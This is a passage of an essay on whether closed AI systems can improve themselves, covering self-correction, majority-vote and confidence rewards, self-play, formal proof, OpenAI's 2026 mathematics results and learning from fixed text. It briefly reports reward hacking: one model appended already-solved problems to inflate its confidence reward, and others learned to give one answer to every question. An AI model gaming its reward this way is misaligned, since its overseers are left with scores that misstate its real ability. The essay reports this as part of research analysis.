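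These models are now several generations old, and later ones have learned to correct themselves. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a model can learn to do this if training rewards it for ending on the right answer. Their method improved self-correction on competition mathematics by 15.6 percentage points. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025) often abandon a mistaken step partway through a long chain of thought and try something else. DeepSeek-R1 developed this behavior in training that compared its final answers with known ones.

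So these models learned to examine their own work from an outside check, but can now do it without one. A closed system might therefore start out with this skill. However, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, drawing on earlier studies, describes self-revision as levelling off after a few rounds. It adds that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is.

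*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested longer runs of revision. Three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revised their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks ten times. In half of the 144 sequences, the models received one outside check, such as a single calculation, at the third revision. Without the check, the amount of text changed per revision fell by 55% between the first two revisions and the sixth and seventh. After the check, the models changed their answers 28% more than before it.

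This measures editing, though, and a model should stop editing once it has found the right answer. DeVilling gives no accuracy figures but reports that accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or fell slightly, which rules out the explanation that the model stopped because it had corrected its answers. The paper also claims that even a perfect reasoner couldn't learn by working only on its own earlier outputs. That can't be right in general, since a perfect reasoner given the number 8051 could find its factors.

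### Training on the majority vote

A model can also judge its answers without evaluating each one, by answering the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer 45% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 5% of the time. Out of 64 answers, about 29 will be right, and the most common error will appear only a handful of times. Training on the most common answer will push the model's accuracy from 45% towards 100%.

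But if the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 50%, the wrong answer will win about 97% of votes among 64 sampled answers. Training on the winning answers will make the model more confident in the error, and the right answer will almost disappear.

An average score can hide this. If a test has 60 questions of the first kind and 40 of the second, the model starts at 39% accuracy. After training on its own votes, it always gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong, so its score rises to 60%. Yet the original model, given 64 tries at each question, would almost certainly have answered each of the 100 correctly at least once.

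Yuxin Zuo and colleagues tried this in *TTRL* (2025), which stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trained on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. It answered each one 64 times and was rewarded for each answer that matched the most common one. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model did better than the original model's majority votes. The example above doesn't allow for that because it treats every question separately, whereas a network that improves at one problem may also improve at others.

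This result calls for caution because rewarding answers at random can also improve a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with different rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 27.1 when they rewarded the majority answer, and 21.4 when they rewarded answers at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The researchers suggest it came from the model's habit of reasoning in computer code, which works well for it and which it used more often after training. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lack this habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

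Other methods reward the model for confidence. Intuitor, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), gives a high reward when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. With this reward, a model with three billion weights improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics test. A model trained on correct answers scored 63.6%. But when a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned to raise its confidence score by ending its answers with an extra problem it had already solved, and its accuracy collapsed.

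Longer training runs have exposed a more general problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that training on majority votes at first improved the model about as much as training on correct answers. Then performance collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" always matches the majority vote, so it earns the highest possible reward. Stopping early helped, as did training only on easier questions and taking all the votes from the model as it was before training.

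*No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall for rewards based on a model's certainty. The models at first performed as well as models trained with correct answers, but later did worse than before training. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little even at first. We would expect this from sharpening. Once a model has concentrated on the answers it already gave most often, it has little left to gain, but training still rewards greater certainty.

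### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that even training with correct answers may mostly be sharpening. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@1,024 of more than 99.9%.

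Models trained by reinforcement learning were better at small k, but the original models overtook them as k increased. In one comparison on the 30 AIME problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem, both models solved 19 problems. The original also solved four that the trained model didn't, and the trained model solved no others. Training seemed to have made good answers more frequent but lost a few rare ones, as in the voting example.

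This measure can give a model credit for lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest problems, and they found valid solutions. They also saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

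Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. The model improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tasks where the original was already strong, pass@k at large k fell, as Yue's team had found.

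The two results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle the original model can produce any solution, but it may do so too rarely to matter in practice. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the puzzle once in ten billion attempts on average, which is too rare for any experiment to detect. If training on easier puzzles raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the full puzzle about 35% of the time. The training only made existing behaviour more frequent, but it gave the model an ability that it didn't previously have in any useful sense.

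Both teams' training relied on outside checks, so neither result shows that a model could improve by its own judgement. There is some evidence that it can in simple cases. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained a small network on additions of up to ten digits. The network then solved slightly longer additions, trained on its own solutions, and repeated this with longer and longer ones. To keep mistakes from building up, the researchers used majority votes and filtered out suspiciously short answers, but they never told the network which of its solutions were right. It eventually learned to add 100-digit numbers.

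Adding 100-digit numbers takes the same few operations as adding ten-digit numbers, repeated more times, so the network could get most answers right at each new length before training on it. The researchers also chose the order of the problems and knew that length was a good measure of difficulty. For a harder subject, a closed system would have to work out a suitable order itself and notice when its majority answers were no longer reliable.

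## What do self-play and formal proof show?

A program that learns a game by playing against itself avoids both difficulties. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so its problems get harder as it improves, and the rules of the game determine who won.

### How AlphaZero learned

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 and described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018). Its single neural network starts with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats three steps.

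1. *Search.* Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable or that have led to promising positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely explored. The network estimates the result at the end of each continuation, and the program adds that estimate to a running average for every move on the way there.
2. *Play.* The program chooses a move according to how often the search explored it. It plays both sides in this way until the rules end the game with a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
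3. *Train.* The program adjusts the network so that its probabilities match π, the share of the search that went to each move, and its estimates match the results. To do this, it reduces (z − v)² − sum of π × log p.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, because it examines positions that could follow. Training then teaches the network to choose those moves without searching, so the next search starts with a stronger network.

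At first the network's estimates are useless. But a search near the end of a game sometimes reaches checkmate, where the rules give the exact result. The network learns to evaluate positions just before checkmate, and later searches use those estimates to judge slightly earlier positions. As this repeats, the estimates improve for earlier and earlier positions.

Silver's team measured how much search adds in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, and with search it had 5,185. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 2,130-point lead means odds of about 200,000 to one.

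AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, after 12 hours of training, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, after 13 days. The short times are a little misleading, because about 5,000 specialised chips played the chess training games in parallel, and one chip would have needed about five years.

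### Where did the knowledge come from?

AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing itself, without seeing any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large and play better than any person. A chess result carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so the results of 44 million games gave the network, which couldn't have predicted them, up to 70 million bits. An observer with unlimited computing time would have learned nothing new from these results, because the rules, the program and its random numbers already determined every game.

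The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaZero didn't start from nothing, since its designers had built in the tree search. This is fair, though a tree search contains no facts about chess. It matters more for recursive self-improvement that the network produced better training targets as it improved, but the procedure for learning from them stayed the same throughout training. AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply and had nearly levelled off well before training ended.

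Whether this counts as introspection depends on whether the rules are part of the system. Schaul would call AlphaZero closed, because it took in no data from the outside world and the rules ran on the same computers as the network. But the network couldn't change the rules. If it rated a lost position as winning, the game still ended in a loss and training corrected the estimate. AlphaZero therefore had an outside check without any outside data, so its success is little evidence of what a system could achieve by relying on its own evaluations.

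A perfect check also doesn't guarantee that a program will meet every problem it needs to. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned mainly by the same kind of self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97% of their games. The opponent did not play Go especially well. It won because KataGo often fails to recognize when a large ring of its own stones is in danger. The rules would have scored such games correctly, but self-play had not produced enough of them.

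### From games to proofs

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applies a similar loop to mathematics. It searches through possible proof steps, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each one. Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe the training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

AlphaProof started with far more data than AlphaZero did. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Another model created practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the problem's meaning, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then trained on the proofs that Lean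 accepted.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It generated many variants of each problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on the ones it could solve. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither combinatorics problem. A separate program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six. People had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

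### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to train a language model without human-written problems. The same model sets small programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the programs to check the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a task that it always or never solves. For other tasks, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so the reward is highest for hard tasks that it occasionally solves.

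The researchers started from a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, already specialised for programming. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, slightly above the best comparable models trained on human-written problems. Its programming score rose by 5.0 points and its mathematics score by 15.2, although it was trained only on programming. The mathematics gain may overstate the effect of self-training, because Shao's team found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. A Llama model given the same self-training gained only about three points overall.

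Chengsong Huang and colleagues removed the interpreter in *R-Zero* (2025). One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another copy answers each one several times and treats the majority answer as correct. The writer's reward is highest when about half the answers agree with the majority. The average mathematics score of a Qwen3 model with four billion weights rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, 48.4% in the second and 49.1% in the third. The researchers used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to grade the majority answers, and it marked 79% correct in the first round and 63% in the third.

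The question writer can earn the same reward for an ambiguous or faulty question as for one of the right difficulty, because answers can split evenly on either. No outside check removes the bad questions.

The "zero data" in both papers' titles refers only to the last stage of training. The Qwen2.5 models had already learned from up to 18 trillion tokens, much of it human writing and code. AlphaZero could start with random weights because even random moves eventually finish a game. A language model with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would get almost no reward from the interpreter.

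### Why the loops stall

Longer runs have been disappointing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's model tended to set trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined.

Their explanation is that self-play keeps improving a model only while each round adds *learnable information*, which they measure by epiplexity. The model learns nothing from tasks that are too easy, and tasks that are too hard look like noise to it. A model can train itself to solve harder problems because setting and checking a problem often takes less skill than solving it. But the part of the system that sets and checks problems has to improve too, or the tasks will soon be too easy.

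Liu and colleagues add two more requirements. The model needs more weights or more computing time per answer as the tasks get richer, and it should look for outside material suited to its current abilities. Under the second requirement, the system would no longer work only from data it already holds. They argue that a loop without outside material eventually recycles the same kinds of task.

Their evidence comes from small experiments with Absolute Zero's three types of task. Working out a program from its inputs and outputs offered much more learnable structure than the other two types. Larger models at first extracted more structure and then less, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. During self-play, the estimated amount of structure fluctuated instead of increasing, and the model got worse at solving tasks.

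This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. A loop could produce less to learn because the model had already deteriorated for another reason, such as unstable training. The researchers didn't build a system that met their three requirements, so nobody knows whether one would keep improving. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to their stronger claims. Its network stayed the same size and received no outside material, yet it came to play far better than any person. Continued improvement was probably easier for it because a stronger opponent automatically produces harder games.

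### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published the largest collection of results from stored knowledge so far, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model covering 372 groups of results. The collection did not come from a self-play experiment. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems they address and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a result that OpenAI published. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

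A result deserves more trust if a machine has checked it. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372, or 34%. OpenAI may have added proofs between the two counts, or the counts may have used different methods. By either count, more than half of the results had no machine check.

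The first serious errors turned up in three manuscripts, which OpenAI withdrew. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three lacked Lean proofs, as thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of manuscripts with Lean proofs at about 42%. It quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

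Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. It doesn't check whether that statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about, and four days after the release of the October results, nobody had independently confirmed that theirs did. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

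The best-examined later case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and accepted the proof on 10 November. The formal proof is about a million lines of code, and the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The committee could still accept the result because Lean checked the argument, so people had to check only the statement. The harder half of the official problem, about the masses of particles, remains open.

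These results needed no new observations of the world, so they support the optimists' claim that existing mathematics implies far more than people have worked out. They also show that some of these unknown implications could be found with modest amounts of computing. However, they came from a model that had already finished training, and finding a proof doesn't make the model better at finding the next one unless someone trains it on the result.

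The model also had a great deal of human work to draw on. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, and that he knows of no comparable starting point for the half of the problem that remains open. Infobae reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for Navier–Stokes, and that OpenAI denies this.

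Outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI also hasn't published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That list would help show which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

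### What a subject needs

This kind of learning works only in subjects where answers can be checked correctly with little compute, and where there is a supply of problems at the right difficulty.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, because a checker follows a single path while a searcher has to choose among many. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can repeat the multiplication in a few minutes, but finding the two numbers reportedly took him three years of Sundays. If a proof has 30 steps and there are 20 plausible choices at each, a blind search has about 10³⁹ possible sequences to try, while a checker has to verify only 30 steps. A trained network helps by trying the steps most likely to work first.

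Nobody knows exactly how much harder finding a solution has to be than checking one. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of unknowns in the worst case. OpenAI claims to refute this hypothesis in another proof from 26 October. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the text and a Lean proof are public, and that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis will examine them. Even if the refutation is right, finding could remain much harder than checking. A method that took 2 to the power of √n steps for n unknowns would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 unknowns it would still need about 10³⁰ steps.

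The check has to be more reliable for harder problems. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half the model's answers are right, 99% of the accepted answers will be right. If only one in a thousand is right, the judge will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, and the model will mostly train on mistakes. A sound proof checker avoids this, though the model may still learn to exploit a badly written formal statement.

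Difficulty matters because training of this kind works by comparing successes with failures. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds half the time, 99% of problems will produce both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% will, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. A system that sets its own problems therefore needs to make them hard enough that it sometimes fails but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, AlphaProof did it by making easier variants of problems, and the later language-model systems tried to learn the right difficulty, with mixed success.

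Even in mathematics, these conditions hold only partly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that research-level arguments are hard to check without expert review. Translating an argument into Lean replaces most of that review, but a model has to be able to translate it. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

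### Does the skill transfer?

Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. A model could still get better at such work by practising on problems with reliable checks and applying the same habits of reasoning. Absolute Zero's model improved at mathematics after practising only programming, which is some evidence for this. R-Zero's model, which practised only mathematics, also gained 7.5 points on tests of general reasoning.

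In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or other tools, that earned a gold-medal score on that year's Olympiad problems. Three former medallists graded the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. However, using one method to train two models doesn't show that practice at proofs makes a model better at office work. Showing that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the mathematics.

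Maggie Huan and colleagues ran a test closer to this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 published models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other skills, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some. So training on mathematics can improve other skills, but this depends on the training method, and a high mathematics score is poor evidence that it has happened.

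Even this evidence mostly concerns questions with known answers, because researchers need to score the results. We can learn much less from it about judgements that take years to prove right or wrong, such as which research programme to fund. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for reaching human-level AI won't be easy to check.

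Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist, argues in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the Yang–Mills problem suited a language model because the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check each line. Quantum gravity, by contrast, has no agreed statement to prove, and physicists first have to choose the right principles. A model very good at proofs would work out the consequences of each choice much faster and could discard any that were inconsistent, but choosing among the rest would still take experiments.

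## How much more can be learned from a fixed body of text?

Most human writing can't be verified by anything like a proof checker, so a closed system has to learn more from it in other ways. Researchers can measure how much more a model can learn from a fixed text by adding computation and seeing how far its loss on unseen text falls. A useful unit is the *data multiplier*, the factor by which the text would have to grow for ordinary training to reach the same loss. With a multiplier of 3, a model trained on a million words reaches the loss that ordinary training would need three million words to reach.

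Such a result is evidence about closed systems only if all the model's information came from the fixed text. Many of the newer methods use synthetic text. If a stronger model wrote that text, it may contain knowledge from that model's much larger training set.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more computation on a text is to read it more than once. Most early large language models read their training text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much rereading helps (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model that read 178 billion different tokens once.

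They fitted a formula to their results. If a model reads U tokens once and then repeats them R times, the training is worth about

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))] fresh tokens.

By the formula, four passes over the text (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times as much as a single pass, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times as much. The total never exceeds 16 times the value of a single pass, however often the model rereads the text.

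In practice, too much repetition can harm a model. Some models trained on the same text 44 times got worse partway through, which the formula doesn't allow for. They were *overfitting*, or learning accidental details of the training text that don't help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that the right adjustments to training could prevent this.

### Getting more from each pass

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens from the web and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing. With the usual methods, including rereading the text and using larger models, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

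Their first change was to increase *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it, which makes it harder for the model to memorise incidental details of wording. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. The loss now kept falling as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

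The second change was to train several models on the same text and average their predictions, which is called *ensembling*. The models start from different random weights and see the text in a different order, so they may learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

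These losses correspond to data multipliers of 2.29 for weight decay alone and 5.17 for both changes. Both figures are extrapolations. The best single model the researchers trained had a multiplier of 2.09, and an ensemble of five had 3.75. The baseline was ordinary training that already included rereading, so these gains are in addition to any from rereading. Because no outside model was involved, this is the clearest evidence that more computation can extract more from the same text.

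It is also evidence of a limit, since 5.17 is the estimate for infinite computation. Even five times as much text improves prediction only modestly. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited text would still leave a loss of about 1.9, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 closes about a third of the gap to 1.9.

Kim and colleagues found multipliers above five at every dataset size they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves predict the same for larger datasets. But some language models train on nearly 10,000 times that much text, and nobody has checked the prediction at that scale.

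The same paper reports a much larger multiplier, 17.5, for teaching mathematics to an existing model with three billion weights. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. However, the single model used the original training settings, which probably accounts for some of the 17.5. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and it might have helped the larger run too.

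### A model that learns from its equal

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing to run as one of its members. To avoid the extra computing, the researchers had the ensemble write new text and trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They then tried the same thing with text from a single model. A model with 300 million weights generated text without a prompt, and a new model of the same size was trained on this text together with the original 200 million tokens. The best model of that size trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 3.57. The new one reached about 3.43, as low as the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained that way.

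This is consistent with the earlier argument that a model gains nothing by copying itself, because that argument concerns a model that trains only on its own output. The new model also had the original text, which protects against model collapse. The data-processing inequality limits the new model to what the original text contains, but the first model had extracted only part of that. The new model also began with different random weights. One theory is that it ends up combining what the first model learned with what it would have learned by itself, much as an ensemble of two models would.

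This is a case of closed improvement, with no new text, no checker and no attempt to pick out the better samples. But it is only a single round, and if the theory is right, further rounds should reach the limits of ensembling.

### Writing out what a text implies

Students often learn a textbook by writing notes that connect ideas from different chapters. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) automated something similar with a method called EntiGraph. They gave GPT-4 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each text, GPT-4 listed the important people, places and ideas, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related. These notes came to 455 million tokens.

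Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, trained on the notes and then answered multiple-choice questions about the books without access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the books themselves lowered its accuracy slightly, and training on paraphrases helped much less than training on the notes. The original model scored 60.4% when it could search the books while answering, so training on the notes produced 80% of the gain that searching the books did.

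GPT-4 was a far stronger model than the one that learned from its notes, so this experiment doesn't show what a closed system could do. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes a second version in which the notes were written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the learner. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's notes, but it rose at the same rate with each doubling of the notes. It ended above 51.3%, GPT-4's score on these questions from memory, so at least 70% of the original gain remained. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had still received training that the learner hadn't, so this version wasn't strictly closed either.

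The researchers checked 150 sentences from GPT-4's notes for invented claims. They judged about half to be matters of opinion, and the books supported 94% of the rest.

EntiGraph has no data multiplier in the sense used above, because the questions were about particular books and more text on other subjects wouldn't have helped answer them. But the researchers worked out where the gains should stop. In their mathematical model, the books state some direct links between things, and the notes add every link that follows from a chain of direct ones. If one chapter links A to B and another links B to C, the notes can link A to C.

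Suppose a set of books covers 1,000 things and links each one directly to two others on average, at random. The books then directly link only 0.2% of all pairs, but chains of links connect about 63%. Writing out all these indirect links would increase the number of stated links about 300-fold. Further deduction would add nothing, because the other 37% can't be deduced from these books. Real books are not random networks, but the example shows how stored text can imply far more than it states and still have a definite limit.

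### Filling in the reasoning

Authors also leave out much of the reasoning behind what they write. A web page might give 324 as the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. To understand this, a reader has to work out that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so n is 17 and the larger square is 18².

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) divided web documents about mathematics into short passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the missing background and reasoning for each one. A model with 1.1 billion weights that trained on the expanded documents solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Training on the same amount of raw text gave 5.7%. This is a large gain, but GPT-4o-mini already knew a lot of mathematics, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the documents and how much came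 from that prior knowledge.

In another version, the small model wrote the reasoning itself. It drafted several explanations for each passage, favoured those that best accounted for what the author wrote next, and trained on the result. The improved model then wrote better explanations for the next round. The model kept improving for at least three rounds, and it improved more when it drafted more explanations per passage.

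The text provides a partial check on the model's explanations, because the model can't change what the author wrote, and an explanation that points towards a different conclusion fits it less well. But the model also judges the fit, so this check is weaker than a proof checker. The process also needed a small amount of outside supervision to start. The researchers showed that the loop can run for a few rounds, but not where it would level off.

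### Learning from related documents

Ordinary training treats each document separately, although many documents are about the same things. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to use these connections. Their method first finds pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. A model already trained on the collection then learns to write the second document of each pair given the first. Finally, it writes new companions for documents throughout the collection, and a fresh model trains on the originals and companions together. One companion to a personal guide to San Diego coffee houses, for example, was an essay about espresso machines.

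In the smaller of two experiments, the researchers had 10 billion tokens of real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. A model with three billion weights, trained on the real text 20 times over, averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 points. Using 200 billion different real tokens instead raised it by 5.5 points, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a budget of a trillion, synthetic text provided 48% of the benefit of having more real text, though the comparison model had less than ten times as much.

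If scores rose by the same amount with every doubling of real text, these results would correspond to data multipliers of about 3.5 and 3. The true multipliers are probably lower, because the benefit of extra text flattens out. In a separate test, training on 200 billion tokens twice was nearly as good as training on 400 billion once. The improvement in predicting ordinary text also shrank in the larger experiment. On two collections of unseen text, the synthetic documents provided only about 15% of the benefit of more real text.

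This method comes much closer to a closed system than GPT-4's notes do, because the model that wrote the synthetic documents was trained on the same collection. However, the search for similar documents uses another program to turn each document into a list of numbers, and the system is fully closed only if that program was also trained on this collection alone. In the larger experiment, 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

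The researchers kept the number of training tokens equal, but this leaves out the computing needed to write the new documents. Neither experiment shows how large the gains would be with a larger budget or a second round.

### Do people show that far more is possible?

Optimists often point out that people learn from much less text. Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph paper cites an estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Some models train on 15 trillion tokens, which is at least 150,000 times as much. By comparison, even if the full multiplier of 16 from rereading combined perfectly with the 5.17 from better training, the total would be about 80.

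However, children don't learn only from words. A common estimate is that each human eye sends the brain around ten million bits a second. Over 13 years of waking life, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly ten times as much raw data as in 15 trillion tokens. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a 2023 forum essay about limits on runaway self-improvement, suggests that the senses could provide a hundred or more times as much input as language.

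This weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. Much of the information the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. They also learn a lot about the world through touch and hearing, but nobody needs trillions of words to learn a language.

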